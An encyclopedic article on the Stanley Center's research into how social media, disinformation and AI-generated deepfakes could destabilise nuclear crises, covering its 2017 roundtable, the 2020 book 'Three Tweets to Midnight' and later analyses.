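# The Stanley Center for Peace and Security on AI, Disinformation and Nuclear Risk

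## The Stanley Center and its 2017 roundtable on nuclear crises and social media

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a private policy organisation in Muscatine, Iowa. It brings experts together on climate change, nuclear weapons and mass violence, and publishes the results. In 2017 its nuclear programme began examining whether social media and false information could push the leaders of nuclear-armed states towards war, which few security researchers had studied. The Center held a roundtable on the question that October and helped produce a book on it in 2020. In 2019 it also ran workshops on military AI and on the ethics of open-source analysis, the study of weapons and conflicts using public material such as satellite images, photographs and social media.

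### The organisation and its readouts

Max and Betty Stanley founded the organisation in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. They based it in Muscatine, the home of Max Stanley's two companies, according to the Stanley Center's *Local Commitment*. When the Stanley Center (2019) announced its present name, it recalled that Max Stanley believed in the United Nations and meant the foundation to help it thrive. The new name took effect on 11 November 2019. Keith Porter, then its president, told the radio station WVIK that the word "foundation" had misled people into thinking it only gave out grants. It uses its endowment to fund programmes that it runs alone or with partners.

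The Stanley Center's *Our Approach* describes those programmes as meetings, commissioned research, fellowships and support for journalists. After a roundtable, the chairs and a rapporteur (the person who keeps the record) write a readout, a summary of the discussion as they understood it. The participants do not review or approve the text, so a readout has only the authority of the three or four people who wrote it, much less than that of a consensus statement or a research finding.

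In 2026 the nuclear programme focuses on risk reduction, the practical arrangements that help states avoid using the weapons they have. *Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanley Center's public description of the programme, cites as models hotlines, agreements on incidents at sea, and the centres through which the United States and Russia exchange notices. It doesn't mention AI or disinformation by name, but it warns that states are applying "emerging technologies" in ways that intensify the risks. An earlier version of the page, from about 2023, had the same phrase. The programme still includes open-source analysis, through an event at which practitioners worked together on nuclear problems. Outside the nuclear programme, the Stanley Center has a publication on disinformation and identity-based violence, listed on its page at the humanitarian news service ReliefWeb. The programme page is short and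 leaves a good deal out, so the nuclear staff may not have dropped the subject of disinformation, though they no longer advertise it.

### The October 2017 roundtable

In spring 2017, three people in a conference room at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation wondered whether a tweet could lead to nuclear war. They were Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, Harold Trinkunas, the centre's deputy director, and Benjamin Loehrke, a programme officer for nuclear policy at the Stanley Foundation. Donald Trump was using Twitter at the time to trade threats with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. One of the three recounted the discussion in a later interview with Jonathan Movroydis for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

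The three chaired a roundtable that October at the foundation's annual Strategy for Peace Conference in Virginia, with Danielle Jablanski of the foundation as rapporteur. The Stanley Foundation published their summary of the discussion, *Three Tweets to Midnight*, in February 2018. The title plays on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself.

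Devon Terrill, in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem*, described the group as nuclear weapons experts, political psychologists and digital media experts. The list of nineteen participants supports this description. James Acton came from the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people judge risk, and Jeffrey Berejikian had written on the psychology of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. John Scott-Railton came from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats, and Ben O'Loughlin is a professor of politics who works on media and conflict. No one on the list worked for a social media company. No one had an affiliation in Russia, China, India, Pakistan or North Korea either, although the readout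 names crises involving four of those five countries as the ones to worry about.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate. An information ecosystem consists of the sources, channels, producers and consumers of information in a society, and the ways they affect one another. The chairs took their definition from Internews, an organisation that supports local media, and noted that no common definition exists. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* traces the word to Soviet intelligence operations of the Cold War. Misinformation is false information spread by people who may believe it. Disinformation planted by a government can become misinformation when a believer passes it on. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a foreign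 public or its leaders believe or do.

Loehrke told Movroydis that during the roundtable the chairs' focus broadened from the risk of someone misreading a single tweet to everything that shapes a leader's thinking before the tweet arrives.

### Why the early phases of a crisis matter most

The argument starts with the media. Publishing has become cheap and fast, while checking a claim still takes time and money, so unverified information gets out first. Professional journalists have lost much of their power to decide what reaches the public. Platforms steer people towards messages that fit their existing beliefs, and automated accounts, or bots, can spread a claim widely. Refuting a falsehood takes longer than spreading it, and a group of people who trust one another may accept it before fact-checkers respond. This applies directly to leaders, because the chairs treat communication as a social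 process through which a community builds and keeps shared beliefs, and a president and a few close advisers form such a community.

The chairs then turn to psychology. The political scientist Michael Brecher held that a crisis begins when information makes leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a probability of military involvement, and limited time to respond. These perceptions produce stress. People under stress attend to fewer things, take in less that contradicts their beliefs, and consider fewer options. They fall back on heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick answer without deliberation. Leaders are as prone to this as anyone else. The chairs also cite prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, which holds that people who feel they are already losing tend to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. A leader in a crisis may well feel that way.

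The decision to use nuclear weapons generally falls to a single political leader, who would have little time to weigh evidence. The chairs cite an estimate that in some scenarios the leader would have four minutes or less, and Trinkunas later spoke of about thirty minutes before an attack seriously degraded land-based missiles. The leader will therefore rely largely on a picture of the adversary and the situation that formed earlier, partly before the crisis began. False information is most likely to influence the decision by gradually changing that picture in the early phases of a crisis, or in the days, weeks or years before one. The chairs thought such gradual influence much more likely than a leader waking up one morning and deciding to use a nuclear weapon.

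Some steps in this argument have much stronger support than others. Research on stress and judgement goes back decades, but the claim that social media now shape leaders' beliefs in a way that older media did not is a conjecture. The chairs call it unclear under which conditions, if any, such influence is possible, significant or different from before. Even if late decisions rest on early beliefs, it does not follow that falsehoods make up much of those beliefs, because a leader's beliefs about an adversary also come from intelligence briefings, domestic politics and personal experience.

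O'Loughlin came away sceptical. His essay *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter*, which the readout cites, recalls the "CNN effect" of the 1990s, when journalists and politicians feared that live pictures of suffering would stir up the public and drive weak governments into foreign interventions. Later research largely debunked the idea. Governments had often committed troops weeks before the television crews arrived, and some leaders used the supposed pressure as an excuse for what they had already decided. O'Loughlin argues that every new medium sets off the same alarm about speed and chaos, and he sees only a slim chance that the media of 2017 had brought a change in kind.

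The CNN effect is a good precedent but an incomplete one, because it was a theory about public pressure on governments, and the roundtable also worried about what leaders themselves read. Social media let an adversary address a leader directly, which CNN hardly did. O'Loughlin accepts that a leader glued to social media could be more likely to fall back on cognitive biases. He also agrees with the chairs that the long period before a decision matters more than the moment it is made. Unlike them, he thinks what counts in that period is whether a government has a committed foreign policy strategy and uses its communications to serve it.

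### Three examples

The chairs said that the cases available in 2017 were few and involved low-level conflict. They offered these cases as reasons for asking the question, and the details show how strong each one is as evidence.

In May 2017 hackers planted inflammatory statements in the name of Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website of the Qatar News Agency. They quoted him as calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas. Qatar said it sent alerts within 45 minutes that the material was false, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting it, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. In early June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their partners cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders to its traffic.

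The readout describes disinformation as having "sparked" this crisis, but the evidence suggests that the forgery did not trick governments into a confrontation. The two sides had been feuding for years. Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, the chairs' source, cites research by Marc Owen Jones, who found that a fifth of the Twitter accounts posting anti-Qatar hashtags were bots and that preparations for the campaign had begun in mid-April, before the hack. Ünver concludes that the intention to escalate already existed and that the false material may or may not have affected the decision. In July, American intelligence officials anonymously told the *Post* that the Emirates had orchestrated the hack. The Emirati foreign minister of state, Anwar Gargash, rejected the report (DW, *UAE denies Qatar media hack*, 2017). If the officials were right, one of the governments that punished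 Qatar for the statements knew they were false. In that case, the episode doesn't show that a leader was deceived, but it does show how a forgery can supply a pretext and how little a prompt correction achieves against governments that prefer the forgery. Trinkunas seems to have moved towards this reading, since he described the episode in the later interview as a use of social media to justify escalation.

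The second example concerns an attack with the nerve agent sarin that killed around 100 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. A joint inquiry of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons examined eight scenarios, including that someone had staged the incident to incriminate the government, and found Syria responsible, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). On the day of the attack, however, a website that supports Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, called the attack a "false flag", an operation staged to put the blame on someone else. DFRLab's *How the alt-right brought #SyriaHoax to America* traces how the claim spread. Pro-Kremlin and conspiracy sites copied the article. The next day the American site Infowars ran its own version with the same images, down to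 the same red underlining, and on 6 April the activist Mike Cernovich made the hashtag #SyriaHoax go viral. Over six hours that day, forty hyperactive accounts produced about 3,000 of its 20,000 posts.

For *Information Warfare in the Digital Age*, Sarah White collected 40,325 tweets with that hashtag over roughly three days and only 3,619 with #syriangasattack, the hashtag for the true account. White did not analyse the content of the tweets thoroughly, and a hashtag count does not distinguish people who believed the claim from those who used the tag to attack it. She leaves the effect on public opinion and on leaders to future research.

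The episode shows that a message from a foreign government's supporters can reach part of an American president's political base within two days. It is awkward evidence about escalation, because the disinformation campaign opposed the use of force and Trump launched missile strikes on Syria anyway.

The Pakistani case comes closest to what the roundtable's participants feared. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented Israeli threat to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops into Syria. The article was crude. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that its headline attributed the threat to the Israeli defence minister, while its first paragraph attributed it to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, still answered on Twitter that "Israel forgets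 Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied, also on Twitter, that the report was entirely false, and Asif later deleted his tweet. Meyer writes that the incident was smoothed over, but thinks the same mistake during a real standoff could have been disastrous.

A senior official of a nuclear-armed state took a clumsy fabrication for fact and responded in public with a reference to nuclear weapons. This is the only one of the three cases in which a false story appears to have misled someone near the top. But no crisis was under way, and the only result was a tweet. A defence minister is also not the single political leader on whom the chairs' argument depends. Neither Dawn nor Meyer traces the article to a government, so it may not have been an influence operation. The correction appeared on the same medium as the error, which is a small point in the medium's favour.

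The chairs also cited Trump's own tweets about North Korea, which were genuine and which the White House treated as official statements. The separate worry here was that the North Korean government would misread them. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defence, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he feared a miscalculation if the tweets continued.

### Stabilising effects and open questions

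The chairs also thought that the new media might calm a crisis. Billions of phones have cameras and location receivers, and together with commercial satellites and seismographs they let outsiders check governments' claims. One participant had used live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile while it was still in flight. Bellingcat, a network of citizen investigators, had exposed falsehoods about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and about the Syrian government's chemical attacks. The chairs expected intelligence services to gain little from such work because they have better sources. The benefit lies in publicity, because a leader who cannot hide preparations for an attack may hesitate to begin them. This too is a hypothesis, and the same exposure could deprive leaders of the privacy to think or back down quietly. O'Loughlin, who welcomes open-source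 analysis, notes in passing that it can go wrong.

The other hopeful example was the diplomacy behind the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. One participant argued that the parties had tacitly coordinated their public messages, and O'Loughlin makes the same case in his essay. He writes that American and Iranian leaders recognised which hard-line statements the other side needed to make at home and let them pass, while they used Twitter to show that the talks were progressing. He adds that an offer on social media can be credible because it is public, and that it puts pressure on the adversary to answer. However, the Iran talks were a long negotiation in which both sides wanted a result, so they offer little evidence about an exchange of threats with only hours to respond.

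The readout, part of a series called "Readout & Recommendations", mostly recommends research. The chairs write that it raises more questions than it answers, and they suggest games that simulate the use of social media in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. They ask whether online humiliation affects a leader's judgement, and whether a surge of calls for war from a leader's own supporters could make that leader more inclined to use nuclear weapons first. They also ask about the "commitment trap", in which a leader who has made a public threat feels bound to carry it out. Other questions are whether an adversary could use disinformation to weaken trust between the United States and the allies it has promised to protect, and whether governments should try to manage social media during a crisis at all.

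The chairs took these questions to a larger workshop of forty experts at the Hoover Institution, and then to the 2020 book. One of the chairs, Lin (2025), raised the subject again in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pugwash movement of scientists. He listed an adversary's use of AI "to expose decision makers to disinformation" among the important research themes, separately from interference with nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems by which leaders are warned of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The talk itself dealt with another theme, the risks a state runs by using AI itself.

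## The 2020 book on how false information could worsen a nuclear crisis

To follow up on the 2017 roundtable, the Stanley Foundation and its partners at Stanford commissioned a set of working papers, including *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* by Slovic and Lin (2018), and held a second workshop at the Hoover Institution in September 2018. The project ended with *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book of ten chapters by fourteen authors, which Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke edited and Hoover's press published in 2020. The Stanley Center, Hoover and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation jointly supported the book, but the editors state that its views are only their own and the authors'.

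Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020) point out in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information* that most theories of crisis stability assume leaders weigh the best available evidence with the national interest in mind. The book considers what happens to those theories if the evidence is bad and the leaders are hurried. Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) begin *Retweets to Midnight* by imagining the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with social media. Amateurs with satellite pictures might have announced the Soviet missiles before President Kennedy did, and disgruntled officials might have leaked the military chiefs' advice to invade.

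In the real crisis, Kennedy deliberated for six days before he spoke to the public, and two leading newspapers held back the story until he had. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) write in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* that both he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reacted aggressively at first and grew more cautious later. Two points in their chapter weaken the comparison. Satellites would probably reveal such a deployment earlier today, and the slow communications of 1962 were also dangerous, because private messages between the two leaders took hours or days while events at sea continued.

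### Fast thinking under information overload

Rose McDermott of Brown University argues in her chapter that most people treat a plausible story as true. As Trinkunas and colleagues summarise her argument, two recent changes make this worse. People trust institutions and experts less, so they judge more for themselves, and no editor checks the news they get from social media. Overwhelmed by the volume of information, they judge a claim by how simple and familiar it is, whether it fits what they already believe, and how many others seem to believe it.

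Slovic and Lin (2020) apply this to the person who decides on nuclear use. If every life has equal value, the value of saving lives should rise in proportion to their number, and faster when the losses threaten the survival of a whole people. But people feel most strongly about the first life at risk. Each further life adds less feeling, a flattening Slovic calls "psychic numbing", and beyond some point the total can even fall. A planner who feels this way can approve millions of deaths and sincerely think them proportionate, as the laws of war require. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, the chapter reports that the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The planners had replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without anyone making a new judgement that so much killing was necessary.

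Late in their argument, Slovic and Lin turn to social media. They reason that its short, image-heavy messages, which reward engagement, encourage fast thinking, so leaders who use it heavily are more likely to act rashly. The research on numbing is substantial, but their historical cases come mostly from the decades before Twitter, and these show that leaders can think badly about nuclear war without it. The editors list the link between social media and fast thinking as an open question with few academic studies on it. They also mention research suggesting that people think more slowly when the stakes are high and personal, which would counter the effect Slovic and Lin describe.

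The same chapter discusses a less familiar concern about the crews who would carry out a launch order. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, thought national cohesion might depend on keeping any agonised debate about nuclear use from them. Crews with phones would probably hear of it, and an adversary might then try to sow doubt among them directly, hoping some would not carry out their orders. This would weaken deterrence but also make a launch less likely, so it could raise or lower the risk of war.

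### Automated propaganda and the Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent mobile phones a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Tulsi Gabbard, who then represented Hawaii in Congress, quickly said on Twitter that the alarm was false. Governor David Ige took fifteen minutes to get into his Twitter account. According to CNBC, he knew within two minutes that there was no missile but did not know his password. The authorities took thirty-eight minutes to fully retract the alert.

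Kumleben and Woolley (2020), in *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, describe a hypothetical attack modeled on this episode. North Korean hackers set off a similar false alarm and follow it with a flood of alarming falsehoods, which prolongs the panic and adds to the damage from other cyberattacks. The attack relies heavily on bots. Some stay dormant for years and then activate together, some repost a claim until it looks popular, and others bury a useful hashtag under irrelevant posts. Disorder puts pressure on elected leaders to react, and an adversary who expects a panicked country to give way in negotiations may take greater risks.

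In a slower version of the attack, people would learn to ignore warnings. In 2005, almost nobody obeyed a mistaken order to evacuate Connecticut. American forces in Korea have reported receiving false evacuation orders by text message and Facebook. The authors see this as a sign that North Korea understands the method.

The Hawaii alert was an official mistake that involved no adversary or bots. It is good evidence that a false alarm can stand for half an hour and that officials may not be ready to correct it on the medium people are watching. But Kumleben and Woolley report no effect on either government's decisions, so the last step, from a frightened public to a president's choice about using force, is conjecture.

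Their other case is from Britain's 2017 election, when Labour Party officials who disagreed with their leader, Jeremy Corbyn, aimed online advertisements at him and his close aides so that he would think the campaign was following his instructions. A former party communications director put the cost at around £5,000. Kumleben and Woolley call this the first solid evidence that anyone had targeted social media advertisements to influence a decision maker, and think a foreign state could easily do the same. But the people who fooled Corbyn worked for him and misled him only about his own advertising, and changing a leader's view of a hostile power would be much harder.

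### Misread intentions and provocative rumours

A government that mistakes an aggressive adversary for a frightened one may invite attack by making concessions, while the opposite mistake may lead it to make threats that provoke the war it wants to avoid. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr argue that more information does not prevent either error, because the hard part is interpreting it, and that the current information ecosystem makes interpretation harder. When foreign policy becomes a partisan matter, officials find it harder to agree on what an adversary wants, and their own country's shifts of position confuse the adversary. Leaks and constant news coverage deprive leaders of time to think in private.

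Today's leaders can communicate faster than those of 1962, but they may not trust what they hear. If a state has routinely denied its own operations, others may not believe its reassurances in a crisis. This is among the book's more persuasive arguments because it doesn't depend on social media changing anyone's opinion. The book also discusses deliberate deception during a crisis, such as an unverified report of a nuclear explosion in contested territory, and notes that information operations reached individual mobile phones in the Ukraine conflict that began in 2014.

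However, they do not want leaders to feel perfectly safe. Nuclear weapons would deter nobody if everyone were certain that a crisis could never turn nuclear, so measures that stabilise a crisis can weaken deterrence.

Kelly Greenhill's chapter is about what she calls "extra-factual information": rumours, conspiracy theories, myths, propaganda and fake news. Leaders find it attractive in a crisis because it angers the public, which makes their threats more credible. An adversary should conclude that a leader with an angry public behind him will not back down. But as Trinkunas and colleagues explain in their summary of Greenhill, the rumour also reaches the adversary's public, and the adversary's leader must then answer with a provocation or look weak. Neither side can easily withdraw a story that its own people now believe. Greenhill calls the result political escalation, in which states adopt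 harsher rhetoric, wider war aims or looser rules for the use of force before any shot is fired. Jablanski and colleagues support part of this with research showing that publics strongly disapprove when leaders do nothing about a provocation. That finding explains why a leader might feel trapped, but not how often this happens because of a rumour rather than a real provocation.

### Blowback

Blowback occurs when the leaders or public of a state come to believe propaganda that the state itself spread. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera introduced the term in this sense. Lewis (2020), in *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, uses it to argue against the comforting assumption that elites do not believe what they tell the masses. His example is Yuri Andropov, who as head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, decided that the Reagan administration was planning a nuclear first strike.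 KGB officers abroad did not dare to disagree. Operation RYAN, which looked for signs of the attack, produced fabricated reports that confirmed the fear. The fear contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Andropov was leading the Soviet Union.

The first of Lewis's two contemporary cases begins in August 2016, when an anonymous person at a Romanian forum asked a former president, Traian Băsescu, whether the United States might move its nuclear weapons from Turkey. Băsescu doubted it, but a newspaper reported the exchange. The news site Euractiv then wrote, citing two unnamed sources, that the weapons were already on their way to Deveselu, an American missile defence site in Romania. Deveselu had no aircraft to deliver the bombs and nowhere to store them. The Russian outlet Sputnik still published at least four stories on the report within days. Lewis believes this was a Russian disinformation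 campaign, though he calls the evidence circumstantial.

The rumour fitted an older Russian claim that the United States could secretly turn its missile defences in Romania and Poland into nuclear-armed offensive missiles. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, said in 2009 that the Russians believed this about interceptors planned for Poland. Russian negotiators insisted on a clause against such conversion in New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin has said that conversion would take hours and that Russia could not see it. In a crisis, a leader who already suspected a conversion could become convinced that it had happened.

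Lewis makes a better case that Russian officials hold this belief than that their own propaganda caused it. Gates spoke seven years before the Deveselu rumour. Lewis concedes that conversion is feasible and that a US Senate report proposed studying the type of interceptor deployed at these sites as a possible offensive missile. Russian planners could have reached the same fear through ordinary worst-case reasoning. He adds that nobody can know what Putin really believes. Jablanski and colleagues omit this caution in their introduction and write that Russian negotiators came to believe the story.

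The second case concerns a belief, held by many officials in Washington, that Russia has a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", meaning it would use a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war on its own terms. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review adopted this view and proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles in response. Lewis cites three specialists, among them Ven Bruusgaard, who find the evidence for such a strategy weak. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order retaliation. Lewis thinks Yeltsin did nothing because he did not believe Bill Clinton would attack him. The low-yield plan requires a Russian president to see a real missile coming, wait for it to explode, and accept that its yield was low. Putin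 has said he would treat the use of a nuclear weapon of any yield as a nuclear attack.

This case does not fit the definition of blowback well, since nobody has shown that American officials invented the theory as propaganda. It better supports Lewis's broader point that experts and officials choose facts to suit what they already believe and then build weapons accordingly. The United States deployed the low-yield warhead around the time the book appeared. Neither case depends much on social media, although this one includes a Twitter exchange. A Moscow analyst asked whether Russia should fear that America had the same strategy, intending to show how absurd the reasoning was, and one of the review's architects replied "Yes!!!!!!!"

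### O'Loughlin's scepticism and the editors' answer

The editors describe several limits on what disinformation can do. Great powers still have far greater material strength than small ones and may begin to retaliate when influence operations hurt them. This should discourage weak states from using falsehoods to coerce strong ones, but a large arsenal does not keep a state from misreading a situation. Governments whose propaganda has misled their own officials may also learn to use it less, though this blowback will hardly restrain those who only want to cause confusion.

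The most serious doubts come from O'Loughlin (2020), the sceptic of the 2017 roundtable. In *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises*, he argues that social media have merely revealed divisions that were always there. People interpret a crisis through long-held stories about their own country and others, which he calls identity narratives. These are rooted in families and communities that messages from abroad rarely penetrate. He cites an analysis of 49 field experiments on political campaigning, in which the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. He also warns that people tend to think the media influence everyone except themselves, so officials who presume that enemy propaganda is swaying their citizens may try to control public debate for no good reason.

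Kate Starbird's chapter illustrates the gap he points to. She mapped about 1.35 million tweets about NATO and found pro-Russian accounts mingling with both left-wing critics of the alliance and the American alt-right. She could establish who was talking to whom, but the long-term effect on support for NATO remained unknown.

O'Loughlin's evidence has limits too. Campaign experiments measure whether voters switch candidates, which is very different from whether a frightened public demands retaliation. He accepts that an average effect of zero could result from people moving in opposite directions, and that platforms which profit from outrage may strengthen identity narratives. The main limit is that his chapter is about publics, and a president who misjudges an adversary can start a war even if no citizen changes an opinion.

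Trinkunas and colleagues call O'Loughlin's chapter a valuable caution rather than trying to refute it, and ask for research on whether social media have changed the influence of public opinion on foreign policy. They suggest that opinion may be resilient in the long run but still shift briefly, which could be enough in a crisis. They also expect influence operations to multiply because they are cheap and seldom provoke retaliation, but this is little evidence that the operations will succeed. The editors' recommendations answer O'Loughlin better, since most would make sense even if he were right about the public.

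### The four recommendations and what became of them

The first recommendation is for social media companies and the governments that regulate them. Since American law protects speech, the editors would rather regulate the business model than the content, for instance by requiring platforms to show where material comes from. This would slow rumours and automated propaganda and might make people less prone to fast thinking. The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Services Act of 2022, which obliges the largest platforms to assess risks to public security, disclose who pays for advertisements, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The act still leaves platforms largely free to sell users' attention to advertisers. The United States has passed no comparable federal law, and in January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the end of its American fact-checking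 programme.

The second measure would have nuclear-armed states, and the United States in particular, give their leaders more time to decide. Much of the time pressure comes from missiles in fixed silos, which a president may feel pressed to launch before an incoming attack destroys them. The editors propose dropping the requirement to be able to launch on warning, abolishing the silo-based missiles, or making them mobile. Slovic and Lin also call time pressure the biggest distortion. More time would interrupt fast thinking and give leaders a chance to discover a false alarm, but extra minutes before a launch decision would do little to correct a mistaken picture of the adversary formed over years. Policy has moved in the opposite direction. The US Air Force chose a new silo-based missile, Sentinel, to replace its old ones, and China has built hundreds of new silos. McDermott (2026), writing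 about leaders with dominant styles, still counts increased time pressure among the factors that aggravate the nuclear danger.

Under the third, no individual could order the use of nuclear weapons alone. The editors cite a proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that would require the secretary of defence to certify that an American president's order was valid, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, before the president could initiate a nuclear strike. The rule would guard against one person acting on impulse or on propaganda aimed at them. It would help less against blowback, because close advisers tend to share the president's beliefs and both officials owe the president their jobs. Congress has not adopted the rule. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would instead ban first use without a declaration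 of war, but it has not become law either.

The fourth would place teams of specialists in information warfare beside senior decision makers. Intelligence agencies already vet information on its way to leaders, but a social media post can bypass them and reach a leader in the final meeting. The team would explain where such material came from and what the people behind it might want. Trinkunas and colleagues think this is more feasible than shielding whole populations, which invites accusations of partisanship. But Kumleben and Woolley worry most about leaders who distrust their own intelligence services, and such leaders could ignore the team as well. No nuclear-armed state appears to have announced such a team. France and the United States set up offices to track foreign influence operations in 2021 and 2022, but these served the wider government and the public, and in 2025 the American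 office was subject to deep cuts to the intelligence director's staff.

None of the four deals directly with blowback, for which Lewis proposes separate remedies. He suggests letting Russian inspectors visit the missile defence sites and inviting American officers to observe Russian exercises and talk to the general staff. The inspections that existed when he wrote, under New START, stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

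## Deepfakes in a nuclear crisis: how far the argument extends

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to appear real. The word comes from the name of a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Journalists first reported on deepfakes two months after the Stanley Center's 2017 roundtable, so the participants could hardly have discussed them, and the Center's readout of the meeting does not mention them.

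The 2020 book had more room to discuss deepfakes, but none of its ten chapters is about them, and its index has no entry for them or for artificial intelligence. The chapter on automated propaganda would have been the natural place, but there Kumleben and Woolley say only that advances in AI help propagandists amplify some ideas and suppress others. In their conclusion, Trinkunas and colleagues treat AI as a military technology that might reveal hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. The Stanley Center's announcement of an online discussion of the book in April 2020 mentions disinformation and social media, but not deepfakes.

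The Center's own work on nuclear crises therefore seems to contain no argument about deepfakes. Others have since made the argument, including two of the book's editors, Lin and Trinkunas, and Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who did not write for the book.

### What AI adds to the 2017 argument

Lin returned to the subject in March 2026 with *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The chairs of the roundtable had observed that publishing a claim takes much less effort than checking it. Lin adds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made fabrication easy as well. They produce enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, images and video. People with little expertise can use them, so more groups can now corrupt the information environment.

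Part of this restates the older argument. In an extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026), Lin writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". No publicly documented nuclear crisis supports that comparison.

His point about analysts is newer and more convincing. They must check a plausible false lead before they can dismiss it, so a flood of fakes uses up their time even if it fools nobody, whereas the 2017 argument required someone to believe a falsehood. The newer point also applies late in a crisis, when time is shortest. But intelligence services have always had to sort through noise, and AI may help them do it faster.

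Lin illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios, which involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Such scenarios can show how a fake might do harm, but not how likely that harm is.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin's (2026) introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, deals more with weapons and sensors than with forged media. They argue that new technologies shorten the time for decisions and increase the flow of data, and that hurried people then rely on mental shortcuts. They acknowledge that well-made AI could help leaders pick out real signals and so calm a crisis, but say the roundtable's contributors are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

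### Forged statements and orders

Early in a crisis, a forged statement attributed to a leader could add to the impression that an adversary is hostile. Later, it could seem to announce a mobilisation or an attack.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. A few weeks after Russia invaded in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023 another deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. There is no public evidence that either changed a military decision. The Ukrainian government had warned its citizens to expect a fake surrender, and Zelensky quickly answered with a video of his own.

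A forged video could not launch an American nuclear weapon. Launch crews verify orders by checking coded messages against codes they already hold, not by recognizing a face or voice. A fake might more plausibly discourage a launch. Slovic and Lin worried that an adversary would try to sow doubt among the crews, and a recording in which a commander seemed to urge them to refuse would do that.

The best evidence that a forged statement can prompt a nuclear-armed state to act predates deepfakes. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, as Dawn reported the following week. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then called the real Mukherjee, who denied making the call.

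Unlike any of the roundtable's examples, the hoax reached the president and changed what his armed forces did. It also took effect far faster than the gradual change of beliefs that the roundtable's chairs had thought most likely. It worked at first because it came in the middle of a crisis, when an Indian threat was believable, but it then failed because officials had hours to check with the supposed speaker. AI would make the voice more convincing and the hoax easier to attempt, but the same check would still work if there were time for it.

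In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and seek information from his counterparts. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the case as a sign of how sophisticated such fakes have become. However, an American official told the Associated Press that the attempts were not very sophisticated and had failed.

### Forged evidence of an attack

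Dumbacher worries most about the minutes after American sensors indicate incoming missiles, when officials try to confirm the warning. By her account, they might look at satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A deepfake could therefore enter the process meant to catch mistakes. She adds that Donald Trump looks at deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

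American early warning uses satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. A fake video affects neither, so a deepfake alone could hardly persuade the officers on duty that missiles were coming.

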